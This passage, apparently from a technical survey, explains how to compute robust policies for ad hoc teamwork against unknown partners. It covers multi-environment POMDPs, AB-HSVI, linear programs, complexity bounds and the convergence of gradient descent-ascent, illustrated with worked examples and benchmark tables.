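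In a scenario with one focal copy, the agent faces a POMDP, and the designer needs a single policy for all the scenarios. *Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Probine and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem. The environments share their states, actions and observations but can differ in everything else, and the goal is to find the policy with the highest worst-case reward. In the paper's example, several experts disagree about how to model an endangered bird species, and a conservation planner has no reason to trust one expert more than another.

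In ad hoc teamwork, a different partner changes the transitions and rewards but not what the agent can observe in a given state. Bovy and colleagues treat this as a special case, which others call a hidden-model POMDP.

The size of each POMDP depends on how much the partner remembers. Including the partner's whole history in the state always works, but the number of histories grows exponentially with the horizon. A partner with finite memory needs far fewer states. Tit-for-tat, for example, depends only on its opponent's last move. The nine hand-written partners in Villin and colleagues' three-round prisoner's dilemma need 15 memory states in total, while full histories would take 21 per partner, or 189 in total.

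### Giving nature only the first move

A standard POMDP solver takes one model and one starting belief, so Bovy and colleagues merge the environments into one model by adding the environment to the hidden state, just as a modeller can add the scenario. Nature, rather than a known distribution, sets the probability of each environment before play begins. This merged model is an *adversarial-belief POMDP*, in which nature picks the starting belief from a set. For ad hoc teamwork, that belief is the scenario distribution $\beta$.

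Bovy and colleagues also show that this model is a special case of a one-sided partially observable stochastic game, in which one player, here nature, sees everything and the other sees only its observations. They add an initial step in which nature's action selects the starting state, and nature's later actions have no effect. The added step delays rewards by one step, so they divide the rewards by the discount factor to compensate.

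The agent has only one action available in the extra step. If it had several, it could choose one at random, remember the choice and use it later as a coin toss. In a finite game this precaution is unnecessary, by Kuhn's theorem.

These translations keep the model to a manageable size. Bovy and colleagues prove in the same paper that a designer can also move the differences between environments from the transitions into the observations and rewards, but this makes the model far larger. The new model has to simulate every environment at once, so ten environments with 100 states each become one model with $100^{10}$ states.

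### Value vectors and a linear program

POMDP solvers describe a plan by a *value vector* $\alpha$, which lists the plan's expected total reward from each possible hidden state. For one remaining step, there is a vector for each action. A longer plan chooses an action $a$ and then, for each observation $z$, a shorter plan with vector $\alpha_z$:

$$\alpha(s) = R(s,a) + \sum_{s',z} T(s' \mid s,a)\, O(z \mid s',a)\, \alpha_z(s').$$

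Here $T$ gives the transition probabilities and $O$ the observation probabilities. In the two-round left-right game, the agent chooses a first move and a reply to each move it might see, so it has eight plans.

| First move | Second move | With a left-goer | With a right-goer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Copy the partner | 2 | 0.5 |
| Left | Always left | 2 | 0 |
| Left | Always right | 1 | 0.5 |
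| Left | Opposite of the partner | 1 | 0 |
| Right | Copy the partner | 1 | 1 |
| Right | Always left | 1 | 0.5 |
| Right | Always right | 0 | 1 |
| Right | Opposite of the partner | 0 | 0.5 |

The solver can delete any plan that another plan matches or beats with both partners. Only the two copying plans survive.

Bovy and colleagues then apply the two linear programs behind the minimax theorem to the remaining vectors. Nature's program finds the worst distribution $\beta$:

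$$\min_{\beta, v} \; v \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_\sigma \beta(\sigma)\, \alpha(\sigma) \le v \;\text{ for every vector } \alpha,$$

where $\alpha(\sigma)$ is the plan's value in scenario $\sigma$. The designer's program finds probabilities $y$ for drawing the plans:

$$\max_{y, v} \; v \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_\alpha y(\alpha)\, \alpha(\sigma) \ge v \;\text{ for every scenario } \sigma.$$

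Duality makes the two values of $v$ equal. In the example, the designer always goes right first and then copies, and both programs give $v = 1$.

Producing the vectors is the hard part. With two actions and two observations, there are 2 vectors for one step, 8 for two steps, 128 for three, 32,768 for four and over 2 billion for five. Deleting dominated plans at every stage helps, but the number can still grow quickly. An exact solution to a three-round prisoner's dilemma with one focal copy is easy to compute, because the program has at most 128 plans and nine partners.

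### Searching from the worst starting belief

For larger problems, Bovy and colleagues adapt heuristic search value iteration (HSVI), a POMDP solver that concentrates on situations the agent might reach. HSVI keeps a lower and an upper bound on the best attainable value at every belief. The lower bound comes from the value vectors found so far. The upper bound starts from an optimistic estimate, and the search gradually lowers it. Each search follows the action that looks best under the upper bound and the observation that leads to the most uncertain belief, then improves both bounds along that path.

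Ordinary HSVI closes the gap for one starting belief, which isn't enough when nature chooses it. The adversarial version, AB-HSVI, repeats three steps:

1. Use nature's linear program to find the worst starting belief according to the lower bound.
2. Stop if the gap between the bounds at that belief is less than a tolerance $\varepsilon$.
3. Otherwise, run one HSVI search from that belief and return to step 1.

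When the algorithm stops, the designer's program gives a mixture that guarantees the lower bound $v$ against every starting belief. No policy can guarantee more than the upper bound at the final belief, which is less than $v + \varepsilon$. The designer therefore gets a policy within $\varepsilon$ of optimal without finding every value vector.

Bovy and colleagues tested AB-HSVI on RockSample, in which a robot on a grid searches for valuable rocks. The robot knows where the rocks are but not which are good, and it can check a rock with a sensor that becomes less reliable with distance. The environments differ in which rocks are good, and in all the problems below, exactly one rock is good. Rewards are discounted by a factor of 0.95 per step, and each run had a one-hour limit.

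| Grid | Rocks | States | Environments | Time in seconds | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | two available positions | 9 | 2 | 12 | 16.53 |
| 4 × 4 | near the robot | 33 | 2 | 131 | 15.48 |
| 4 × 4 | far from the robot | 33 | 2 | 1,589 | 13.02 |
| 7 × 7 | near the robot | 99 | 2 | 1,281 | 14.54 |
| 4 × 4 | near the robot | 33 | 3 | 788 | 15.14 |
| 7 × 7 | near the robot | 99 | 3 | unfinished, gap 2.25 | 13.30 |
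| 5 × 5 | far from the robot | 51 | 3 | unfinished, gap 5.34 | 8.15 |

Moving the rocks away from the robot made the 4 × 4 problem take twelve times as long to solve without adding any states. The number of environments also greatly affects solving time. On a 3 × 3 grid with one good rock, solving the robust problem took 2.1 times as long as solving all the individual POMDPs with two environments, 17.7 times as long with three and 65 times as long with four. The kitchen game with ten background partners has ten environments even without self-play, and five-player games with ten background policies have 715 distinct scenarios with one focal copy.

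In the RockSample tests, the robust policy's guaranteed value was close to what the agent could achieve when it knew which environment it was in, and far higher than the worst result when it assumed one environment but was in another.

The bird problems were harder, although they had only two observations. In one with three states, three actions and three experts, AB-HSVI took 59 seconds when the experts disagreed about transitions, 85 seconds when they disagreed about observations and 2,039 seconds when they disagreed about both. With four states, the gap after an hour was 19.6 when they disagreed about transitions and 2.5 when they disagreed about observations. Disagreement about transitions, which is the kind of uncertainty an unknown partner creates, was harder in most of the tests. But difficulty varied widely, and only 35 of 100 random three-state problems with uncertain transitions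 took at least 30 seconds.

### Cutting away scenario distributions

Kleine Buening and colleagues search for the worst distribution by repeatedly ruling out parts of the space of distributions. Their method assumes that the designer can compute a Bayes-optimal policy for any given $\beta$. They use it to minimise regret, but it also works for utility.

In the left-right game, the search for the worst share of left-goers starts with the range from 0 to 1. At the midpoint, 0.5, the best policy is to go left. That policy earns more when left-goers are more common, so no share above 0.5 can be worse for the designer than 0.5 itself, and the search discards the upper half. At the new midpoint, 0.25, the best policy is to go right, which earns more when left-goers are rarer, so the search discards everything below 0.25. Repeating this step converges to the worst share, 1/3.

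With more scenarios, the range becomes a many-sided region and each discarded part lies on one side of a plane. The steps are:

1. Estimate the centre of the remaining region by a random walk.
2. Compute the best policy for the distribution at the centre.
3. Calculate the policy's regret in each scenario. These numbers determine the direction in which its average regret rises.
4. Draw a plane through the centre at right angles to that direction, and keep the side where regret is higher.

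Each cut removes at least a third of the remaining volume with high probability, so after $T$ cuts less than $(2/3)^T$ is left.

A small volume doesn't always mean a precise answer, because the region may be thin in one direction and long in another. Even if the region kept its shape, halving its width with ten scenarios would require reducing a nine-dimensional volume by a factor of $2^9$, which takes about 16 cuts if each removes a third of the volume. With 715 scenarios it would take about 1,220. The number of cuts grows moderately, but each one requires solving a POMDP, which takes most of the computation. Kleine Buening and colleagues kept the horizon to five steps in these experiments so that they could compute the best policies exactly.

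Knowing the worst distribution isn't enough to find a maximin policy, because a best response to that distribution can have a very bad worst case. The designer can save the best policies found during the search and put them into Bovy and colleagues' second linear program. In the left-right game, the first two cuts produce "always left" and "always right", and the program then gives the exact maximin mixture.

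### Why a few policies are enough

Brice, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) prove in *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* that a mixture of at most $n$ deterministic policies is always enough for $n$ environments. They also give an example in which the best mixture leaves out the best policy for each environment. The payoffs below reproduce the example's result.

| Action | Environment 1 | Environment 2 |
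|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 1 |
| b | 1 | 0 |
| c | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| d | 0.6 | 0.9 |

Action b is best in environment 1 and action a is best in environment 2, but tossing a coin between them guarantees only 0.5. Tossing a coin between c and d guarantees 0.75, although neither is best in either environment. A designer who trained the best reply to each environment and then mixed those replies would miss this solution.

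The proof of the bound is geometric. Each deterministic policy is a point whose $n$ coordinates are its utilities in the $n$ environments. A mixture of policies is a weighted average of these points, and by Carathéodory's theorem, some mixture of at most $n+1$ of them gives the same utilities. These points are the corners of a simplex, which is a triangle when $n=2$. Starting at the mixture's point in the simplex, the designer can raise all the utilities equally until reaching the boundary. Each face of the boundary has at most $n$ corners, so mixing $n$ policies is enough to match or exceed the original guarantee.

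The bound can't be lower in general. Suppose there are $n$ partners, each with its own fixed action that no other partner plays, and the agent has one move, earning 1 if it matches its partner and 0 otherwise. A mixture of fewer than $n$ deterministic policies never matches at least one partner, so its worst case is 0.

### Little memory but a lot of time

The problem is still hard even though $n$ policies are enough, because each policy can take exponential space to write down. Brice and colleagues prove that deciding whether some policy guarantees a utility of at least $\lambda$ within a finite horizon is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE contains the problems a program can solve with an amount of memory that grows polynomially with the input, however long it takes. A polynomial-time algorithm for a PSPACE-complete problem would give one for every problem in PSPACE, and few computer scientists expect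 such an algorithm to exist.

The result assumes that the input gives the horizon in unary, so a horizon of 100 takes 100 symbols instead of three digits. Without this convention, even writing down one action per step could take exponentially longer than reading the input. Brice and colleagues know of no complexity result for a horizon written in ordinary digits, even with one environment.

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that the problem is already PSPACE-hard for a single POMDP, so a robust version can't be easier. To show that it is no harder either, Brice and colleagues describe a program that guesses the $n$ policies one action at a time:

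1. Guess an action for the current situation.
2. For each possible observation, update the belief about the state separately in every environment, and drop any environment in which the observation was impossible.
3. Work out the rest of the policy after the first observation, save only its expected reward in each environment, and forget the actions.
4. Do the same for the other observations, then combine the results.
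5. After repeating this for all $n$ policies, check whether some mixture of their rewards reaches $\lambda$ in every environment.

The program stores only one branch of a policy at a time, and the numbers it needs have polynomial length, so it uses polynomial memory. By a standard theorem, a deterministic program can also solve the problem in polynomial memory. Unknown partners therefore don't move the problem into a higher complexity class if there is one focal copy and the partners' memories are small.

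Approximation is still hard if the required precision is part of the input. But the proof uses a tolerance that shrinks exponentially with the size of the problem, so it doesn't show that finding a policy within, say, 1% of the best guarantee is equally hard. Without a finite horizon, no algorithm can compute the exact answer in general, even for one POMDP. If the game discounts future rewards, a designer can still approximate the answer by ignoring everything after a sufficiently late step.

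The classification also depends on nature choosing only once. Brice and colleagues believe the exact complexity of the corresponding problem is still open when an opponent can act at every step.

### A faster solver for short games

Brice and colleagues also built a practical solver that saves time by using more memory. It starts from the known initial states and computes the rewards that different plans can achieve in each environment. At every stage it deletes plans that do no better than another plan in any environment. Each plan needs only one number per environment, whereas a value vector in Bovy and colleagues' method has an entry for every hidden state.

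The table compares the two programs with a one-hour time limit. Brice and colleagues set the older tool's tolerance to zero so that both had to find exact answers.

| Problem | States | Environments | Steps | Older tool, seconds | New solver, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RockSample, 3 × 3, two rocks | 26 | 2 | 4 | 1.7 | 0.23 |
| RockSample, 3 × 3, seven rocks | 574 | 35 | 5 | over 3,600 | 784 |
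| RockSample, 6 × 6, two rocks | 35 | 2 | 6 | 43 | 19 |
| RockSample, 6 × 6, two rocks | 35 | 2 | 7 | 53 | 176 |
| RockSample, 5 × 5, two rocks | 30 | 2 | 7 | 25 | 164 |
| Robot navigation, CIT map | 48 | 2 | 2 | 304 | 0.02 |
| Robot navigation, MIT map | 47 | 2 | 5 | over 3,600 | over 3,600 |

The new solver was usually much faster, and it handled far more environments than Bovy and colleagues had tried. The reported average is 14,537 seconds for the older tool per second for the new one, counting only runs that finished. That average overstates the advantage on longer problems, because the ratio is enormous when the new solver needs only a few milliseconds. On one seven-rock problem with a single step, the older tool took 1,029 seconds and the new solver took 0.0016 seconds. At seven steps, the older tool was faster on both the 5 × 5 and the 6 × 6 grids.

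A tolerance of zero also puts the older tool at a disadvantage. It timed out on the 6 × 6 problem with five steps but solved the same problem with six and seven, so a timeout doesn't always indicate a harder game. Brice and colleagues write that allowing some error had no significant effect on its running time, but their detailed results include dozens of cases that finished only when they allowed it. On the MIT map with five steps, where both programs had failed, the older tool finished in 2,330 seconds with a tolerance of 0.008, when the largest reward was 1. A designer who can accept a small error may therefore do better with the older method on some problems.

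Neither program is practical for long games. On the 3 × 3 grid with two rocks, each extra step made the new solver about nine times slower, and seven steps took 162 seconds. At that rate, ten steps would take about 33 hours. In the navigation problems, an extra step typically multiplied the time by about 14. Even at these short horizons, when the solver didn't delete dominated plans, it ran out of its 16 gigabytes of memory on four of the nine problems in one test.

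### Several copies of the policy

Scenarios with several focal copies are harder still. Each is a Dec-POMDP in which the players must use the same policy. Bernstein, Givan, Immerman and Zilberstein proved in 2002 that finite-horizon Dec-POMDPs are NEXP-complete, even with two players. NEXP contains the problems for which a program can check a proposed solution in exponential time. No polynomial-time algorithm can solve an NEXP-complete problem, and this doesn't depend on any unproven assumption about complexity classes.

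With one copy, a program can save memory by planning one branch of the policy and then discarding it. This fails with two copies, because a player doesn't know what its teammate has seen. The best action after one history depends on what the teammate would do after many histories, and those actions depend in turn on the first player's plan.

Their theorem allows each player to have its own policy, but requiring identical policies doesn't make the general problem easier. Any Dec-POMDP with two roles can be modified so that chance assigns the roles before play and each copy of the policy is told its role. A single policy can then contain separate instructions for the two roles, so the copies can do anything that two different players could. Swapping the seats changes nothing, so the modified game satisfies Villin and colleagues' symmetry assumption. The identical-policy problem is therefore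 at least as hard as the original one, even if self-play is the only scenario.

When the copies can't tell their roles apart, using the same policy can make an easy problem hard. Suppose two copies each choose an action once, without seeing anything, and earn 1 if their actions form a compatible pair. No action is compatible with itself. Two players with different policies could simply pick any compatible pair and earn 1. For copies that randomise separately, a theorem by Motzkin and Straus (1965) gives the highest average utility as

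$$1 - \frac{1}{k},$$

where $k$ is the size of the largest set of actions in which every two are compatible. If three actions are all compatible with one another, the copies can earn 2/3 by choosing each a third of the time. Finding $k$ in general is the clique problem, a standard NP-hard problem, so even a one-step game with two copies can be intractable when there are many actions. A shared coin doesn't help, since it can't raise the best average utility in a single scenario.

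Linear programming also cannot always give the exact answer. In the three-action game, all the payoffs are 0 or 1, but the maximin policy with separate coins plays A with the irrational probability $(3-\sqrt{5})/2$. If a linear program with rational inputs has an optimal solution, it has a rational one, so no such program can return this probability exactly. With a shared coin, the designer needs at most one policy per scenario, by the same geometric argument as before. But the policies in the mixture may have to randomise, and finding them is still as hard as solving the Dec-POMDPs.

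These results apply to the hardest problems of each kind, and particular games can be much easier. In the three-round prisoner's dilemma, for example, a designer can verify the maximin solution without solving the self-play scenario, because no policy can exceed the guaranteed score against the constant defector.

### Limiting the agent's memory

A designer who needs a longer horizon can restrict the agent to a *finite-state controller*, which has a fixed number of memory settings. The current setting determines the probability of each action, and each new observation determines the next setting. In the ten-round left-right game, two settings are enough for a maximin policy. The agent starts in the setting that plays right, then uses the setting that matches its partner's last move. An exact method that listed every plan for the same game before deleting any would have to list $2^{1023}$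 plans.

Galesloot, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2025) use such controllers in *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs*. According to Brice and colleagues, the method calculates how the current controller performs in the worst environment, then adjusts the controller's probabilities to improve that result. Checking a fixed controller is much easier than finding the best policy, because the controller and an environment together form a Markov chain, a random process with no decisions.

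The method gives up the guarantee that its policy has the best possible worst case. A better policy might need more memory, or the adjustments might stop at a controller that no small change can improve. The designer still knows how well the chosen controller does in its worst environment. In ad hoc teamwork with one focal copy, that is enough to guarantee a minimum utility for any mix of the listed partners, even if the exact value of the game is unknown.

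## Whether gradient training finds the equilibrium

Exact solvers work only for small problems. For larger ones, a designer can train the policy and the scenario distribution together by *gradient descent-ascent*, in which the policy takes small steps to raise the utility while the distribution takes small steps to lower it. Villin and colleagues use this method in both of their experiments. When every scenario has one focal copy, a simple version of the method provably reaches a policy that small changes can hardly improve. This guarantee is weaker than reaching an equilibrium, and it doesn't cover their kitchen experiments.

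### One round of training

The program starts with random policy parameters $\theta_0$ and the uniform distribution $\beta_0$. Each round has four steps:

1. Compute the policy's utility $U(\pi_{\theta_t}, \sigma)$ in every scenario. For minimax regret, subtract it from $U^*(\sigma)$.
2. Move the distribution. The average $U(\pi, \beta)$ has slope $U(\pi, \sigma)$ in the weight $\beta(\sigma)$, so the program subtracts $\eta_\beta U(\pi_{\theta_t}, \sigma)$ from each weight. For regret, it adds $\eta_\beta R(\pi_{\theta_t}, \sigma)$.
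3. Project the weights back onto the probabilities. After step 2 they usually don't add up to 1, and some may be negative. The program finds the nearest distribution by shifting all the weights equally and setting any that would be negative to zero.
4. Take a policy-gradient step, $\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \eta_\theta \nabla_\theta U(\pi_{\theta_t}, \beta_t)$.

With one focal copy, the gradient in step 4 is the average, over episodes, of

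$$G \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t),$$

where $G$ is the episode's total reward. The step therefore makes actions more likely if they tend to occur in episodes with high rewards. It uses the old distribution $\beta_t$, so both sides move at the same time. After the last round, the program returns a policy and a distribution from one round, chosen at random.

### Cycling in the left-right game

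Suppose the designer trains the left-right agent this way for maximin utility, adjusting $p$ directly. The step sizes are 0.2 for $p$ and 0.4 for the distribution, and both sides start at one half.

In the first round the agent earns 0.5 with a left-goer and 0.25 with a right-goer. Step 2 lowers the two weights from 0.5 to 0.3 and 0.4. They add up to 0.7, so the projection adds 0.15 to each and gives 0.45 and 0.55. Under the original equal weights, utility rises by 0.25 per unit of $p$, so $p$ goes up by $0.2 \times 0.25 = 0.05$.

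| Rounds completed | Probability of going left | Share of left-goers | Worst-case utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.20 |

At the equilibrium both probabilities are 1/3, but $p$ has moved away from it. The agent keeps shifting towards left until left-goers make up less than a third of partners. It then shifts back towards right, but by the time it favours right, nature has made left-goers very rare and takes several rounds to bring them back. Each round multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by about 1.04 until a probability reaches 0. Training then settles into a loop of about 23 rounds in which $p$ swings between 0 and almost 0.87. If nature reacted to the new $p$ instead of the old one, the loop would stop growing but still wouldn't approach the equilibrium.

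The average of $p$ over the loop is about 0.4, which guarantees about 0.3, but only if the designer draws a new policy from the loop before every episode. If the designer draws one policy and keeps it, the agent could end up always going right.

*On Gradient Descent Ascent for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Problems* (Lin, Jin and Jordan, 2019) studies a remedy in which nature takes much larger steps than the policy. *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (2019) analyses the extreme case, where nature's reply in every round is the worst for the policy, or nearly so. Here nature sends only right-goers when $p$ is above 1/3 and only left-goers when it is below. With a policy step of 0.01, $p$ falls by 0.005 or rises by 0.01 each round, so it soon stays within 0.01 of 1/3. Nature keeps switching, but in the long run it sends left-goers a third of the time, as in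 the equilibrium.

### What the theorem guarantees

Kleine Buening and colleagues apply Lin and colleagues' theorem to minimax regret, with rewards between 0 and 1 and finitely many environments. Their policy is a softmax with separate weights for every history:

$$\pi(a \mid h) = \frac{e^{w_{h,a}}}{\sum_{b} e^{w_{h,b}}}.$$

The designer wants to make the worst-case regret $\Phi(w) = \max_\beta L(\pi_w, \beta)$ small. The theorem guarantees a nearly *stationary* point, where $\Phi$ is almost flat, but not a global minimum. $\Phi$ isn't convex in the weights, and finding the global minimum of a nonconvex function is NP-hard in general.

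Flatness needs a special definition because $\Phi$ has kinks where the worst scenario changes. In the left-right game, worst-case regret is the larger of $1-p$ and $0.5p$. Its slope is −1 below $p = 2/3$ and 0.5 above it, so even a policy very close to the solution doesn't have a small slope. The *Moreau envelope* smooths out the kink:

$$\Phi_\lambda(w) = \min_{u} \Big[ \Phi(u) + \frac{1}{2\lambda} \lVert u - w \rVert^2 \Big].$$

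The envelope at a point is the minimum, over all points, of the function's value plus a penalty for distance from that point. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the envelope of the left-right regret has slope $10(p - 2/3)$ near the kink. At $p = 0.67$ this slope is only about 0.03, while the regret itself still has slope 0.5.

A point is $\varepsilon$-stationary if the gradient of $\Phi_{1/(2\ell)}$ there has length at most $\varepsilon$, where $\ell$ bounds how fast the gradient of $L$ can change. The original function then has a slope of at most $\varepsilon$ at some point within $\varepsilon/(2\ell)$, where a kink counts as having every slope between those on its two sides. These envelope results need unconstrained parameters, so they cover softmax weights but not the probability $p$ itself, which must stay between 0 and 1. *Nonsmooth Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Optimization* (2026) points out this requirement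 and extends the theory to constrained parameters.

With suitable step sizes, the number of rounds needed is of order

$$|A|^3 T^6 \left( \frac{(T^4 + \omega^2)\, \Delta_\Phi}{\varepsilon^6} + \frac{\Delta_0}{\varepsilon^4} \right) \max\left\{ 1, \frac{\omega^2}{\varepsilon^2} \right\}.$$

Here $\omega^2$ bounds the variance of the gradient estimates, and $\Delta_\Phi$ is how far the envelope starts above its minimum. $\Delta_0$ is the starting policy's worst-case regret minus its regret under the starting distribution. With exact gradients, halving $\varepsilon$ multiplies the main term by 64, and doubling the horizon multiplies it by about 1,000 even if $\Delta_\Phi$ stays the same. With noisy gradients, the dependence on $\varepsilon$ worsens to $\varepsilon^{-8}$. For a three-round game with two actions and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the main term is already about $5 \times 10^{11} \Delta_\Phi$,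 so the bound is of little use for estimating actual running times.

The formula also needs a correction. Kleine Buening and colleagues use $\ell = T^2(|A|+1)$, on the grounds that the slope of $L$ in $\beta$ is constant. It doesn't depend on $\beta$, but it does depend on the policy, since it is the policy's regret in each environment. Including this effect for $n$ environments gives

$$\ell \le T^2\big(|A| + 1 + \sqrt{n}\big).$$

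With two actions and nine partners, this doubles $\ell$. Training still reaches a nearly stationary point, but the bound on the number of rounds grows as $\ell^3$, so it becomes eight times as large.

The program returns the iterate from a randomly chosen round because the proof bounds the average squared gradient over all rounds. If training runs long enough, that iterate is likely to be nearly stationary. The proof doesn't show the same for the last iterate.

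### Why nearly stationary is not enough

An exactly stationary softmax policy would be an equilibrium policy in this setting. Stationarity means that the utility gradient is zero under some distribution that is worst for the policy. A softmax gives every action a positive probability, so the agent tries every action after every history that can occur. Each history also has its own weights, so a zero gradient means that no action there is better than any other, given how the agent plays afterwards. The policy is therefore optimal for a distribution that is worst for it, so the two form an equilibrium.

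But training only makes the gradient small, and it can be small for a bad policy. Suppose the left-right agent's weights are −5 for left and 5 for right. It goes left about once in 22,000 games, so its worst-case regret is almost 1, even though 1/3 is achievable. Changing the weights slightly has almost no effect on its behaviour, so the gradient's length is below 0.0001.

Long games make this much worse. If an agent earns a reward of 1 only by choosing correctly between two actions 20 times in a row, an untrained agent succeeds about once in a million episodes. The gradient is then shorter than 0.00001, so the untrained policy already counts as nearly stationary under most practical tolerances. *The Landscape of the Proximal Point Method for Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization* (2020) shows that the envelope is convex only when the original function is, so using the envelope doesn't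 help.

The method sometimes finds the solution. It did so for maximin utility in the three-round prisoner's dilemma, where Villin and colleagues could compute all gradients exactly. That problem is easy in one respect, because the agent doesn't need to learn the right probabilities for a random choice.

### What the kitchen experiments change

The cooking game is too large for exact gradients or separate weights for every history. The table lists the changes Villin and colleagues made or proposed for such problems and the assumption each change breaks.

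| Change | Assumption it breaks |
|---|---|
| Recurrent network | Every history has its own weights |
| PPO, which uses each batch of episodes twice | Each policy step follows an unbiased estimate of the gradient |
| Sampled scenarios, with stored utility estimates | Nature's step uses unbiased estimates for the current policy |
| Trained best responses for regret | $U^*(\sigma)$ is exact |
| A random scenario 5% of the time | Nature may choose any distribution |
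| Delayed copies in self-play | The agent learns in fixed environments |

With a recurrent network, the argument that an exactly stationary policy is optimal no longer holds, though a convergence proof may still be possible. A change that improves the network's behaviour after one history can worsen it after another, and the gradient can be zero because these effects cancel. *Two-Timescale Gradient Descent Ascent Algorithms for Nonconvex Minimax Optimization* (2024) extends the theory to nonsmooth functions, but its guarantee still covers only stationary points.

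The theorem allows noisy gradients, so random sampling alone would be compatible with it, but nature may give some scenarios almost no weight. Although the 5% rule ensures that each of the 11 training scenarios gets at least 0.45% of the draws, estimates for the rarest ones may still come from an older version of the policy, which would bias nature's next step.

The 5% rule also changes the game slightly. The designer now maximises 95% of the worst-case utility plus 5% of the average over all scenarios. If the maximin agent averages $a^*$ and the agent that solves the new game averages $a$, the new agent's worst case is at most

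$$\frac{0.05}{0.95}(a - a^*)$$

below the best possible, or about a nineteenth of what it gains on average. Errors in the best responses also change the game, by shifting the regrets.

The step sizes were 0.4 for the distribution and 0.0002 for the policy. They aren't directly comparable, because the policy's optimiser, Adam, rescales each step. But the distribution fluctuated far more than the policy, as is normal when it updates quickly, and Villin and colleagues smoothed their plots heavily because of this.

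Different runs produced similar distributions, which shows that the procedure is repeatable but not that it found an equilibrium. The population best response was trained to maximise its average score over the training scenarios, yet its average was lower than the maximin policy's, which suggests that training stopped short of the optimum.

### Copies that lag behind

A self-play scenario changes whenever the policy does. Villin and colleagues propose filling the other focal seats with an older version of the policy, $\pi_{t-d}$, so the learner's partners stay fixed during each update. They say this smooths the copies' behaviour and favours convergence.

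Villin and colleagues reward every copy with the average reward of all the copies, which reduces the harm from ignoring how an update changes the other copies. In one round of the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that cared only about its own reward would defect against its copy, since defecting earns more whatever the copy does. With the average reward, cooperating earns 2.5 instead of 1 if the copy defects, and 4 instead of 2.5 if it cooperates. In general, if the other copies are up to date, the gradient with them held fixed is shorter than the gradient that includes changes in every copy, but points in the same direction.

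The delay can make training unstable, though. Suppose two copies earn a reward of 1 only if they choose different actions, so the best policy is a fair coin toss. An agent that trains with its current self and a step size of 0.1 converges to that policy. If its copy is ten rounds old, the agent keeps correcting for a bias it no longer has, and its policy swings around the coin toss by growing amounts. The coin toss is stable again if the step size is below about 0.07. Delayed copies therefore help only if the policy changes little over the length of the delay.

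Self-play also creates poor local optima, which are separate from the flat spots in the softmax. If two copies play the left-right game with each other, gradient training leads them to always go left if $p$ starts above 1/3 and to always go right if it starts below. Always going right earns 0.5 instead of 1, but no small change to $p$ improves it.

### Stronger guarantees for changed games

An extra reward for nature can stop the cycling. Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, add the entropy of the distribution to nature's objective:

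$$\min_\theta \max_\beta \; \sum_\sigma \beta(\sigma)\, R(\pi_\theta, \sigma) + \alpha H(\beta), \qquad H(\beta) = -\sum_\sigma \beta(\sigma) \log \beta(\sigma).$$

Entropy is highest for the uniform distribution, so nature now spreads its weight across scenarios. Its best reply weights each scenario in proportion to $e^{R(\pi_\theta, \sigma)/\alpha}$ and changes smoothly with the policy. The worst-case objective therefore has an ordinary gradient, and the proof doesn't need a Moreau envelope.

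In the left-right game scored by utility, with $\alpha = 0.2$ and the same step sizes as before, training spirals inwards to $p \approx 0.43$, which guarantees a utility of 0.29 instead of 1/3. The same $p$ solves Qu and colleagues' risk-averse problem at $\tau = 5$ when the partner goes left half the time. Both problems penalise nature for moving away from an even mix. With $n$ scenarios, the bonus raises worst-case regret to at most $\alpha \ln n$ above the best achievable.

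Monette and colleagues prove that, with noisy gradients, the number of rounds needed grows as $\varepsilon^{-4}$ with the bonus and $\varepsilon^{-8}$ without it. A smaller $\alpha$ brings the game closer to the original one but requires more rounds. The proof covers neural networks whose outputs change smoothly with their weights, provided the agent gives every action some minimum probability and nature does the same for every scenario. It also includes the effect of the policy on nature's gradient, which Kleine Buening and colleagues left out. The result is a *first-order* Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can improve much by a small step, though a large change of policy might still do much better. Monette and colleagues leave convergence of the last round to future work.

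They too depart from their theory in practice by using PPO and replacing low-scoring levels during training. On one of their three benchmarks, XLand-Minigrid, their method clearly beat earlier ones only when nature maximized learnability instead of regret. That objective isn't opposed to the policy's, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

Researchers have proved global results for some related games. Wang, Ho and Petrik (2023) showed that a policy-gradient method finds the best worst-case policy in robust Markov decision processes where nature chooses transition probabilities separately for each state. An unknown partner doesn't meet this condition, because the same partner determines the transitions in every state. Kalogiannis and co-authors proved in 2022 that a team with a common reward can find an approximate Nash equilibrium against one adversary in polynomial time. Team members take independent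 gradient steps while the adversary plays its best reply, and everyone sees the state. As in the matching game, the designer may improve on such an equilibrium by changing all the copies at once.

### Growing a small table

The difficulty with stationary points comes from adjusting network weights. In a table of deterministic policies and scenarios, utility is linear in both sides' probabilities, and simple learning rules find the value. Androulakis and Dimitrakakis keep a weight for each of $N$ policies. In each round nature replies with the distribution that is worst for the current mixture, and the program multiplies each policy's weight by $1 + \eta U$, where $U$ is its utility under that distribution. If utilities lie between −1 and 1, averaging the mixtures over $K$ rounds gives a worst case at most

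$$2\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{K}}$$

below the value of the game. The number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of $N$. A game with $2^{292}$ deterministic policies would need about 81,000 rounds for an accuracy of 0.1. However, the program would have to update $2^{292}$ weights in every round, and Androulakis and Dimitrakakis found no useful procedure for large problems.

The double-oracle method, which McMahan, Gordon and Blum introduced in 2003, avoids listing all the policies by starting with a small table and adding to it:

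1. Solve the game on the current table by linear programming.
2. Find the best policy against nature's current distribution, and add it as a row.
3. Find the worst scenario for the designer's current mixture, and add it as a column if it is missing.
4. Stop when neither addition improves on the current solution.

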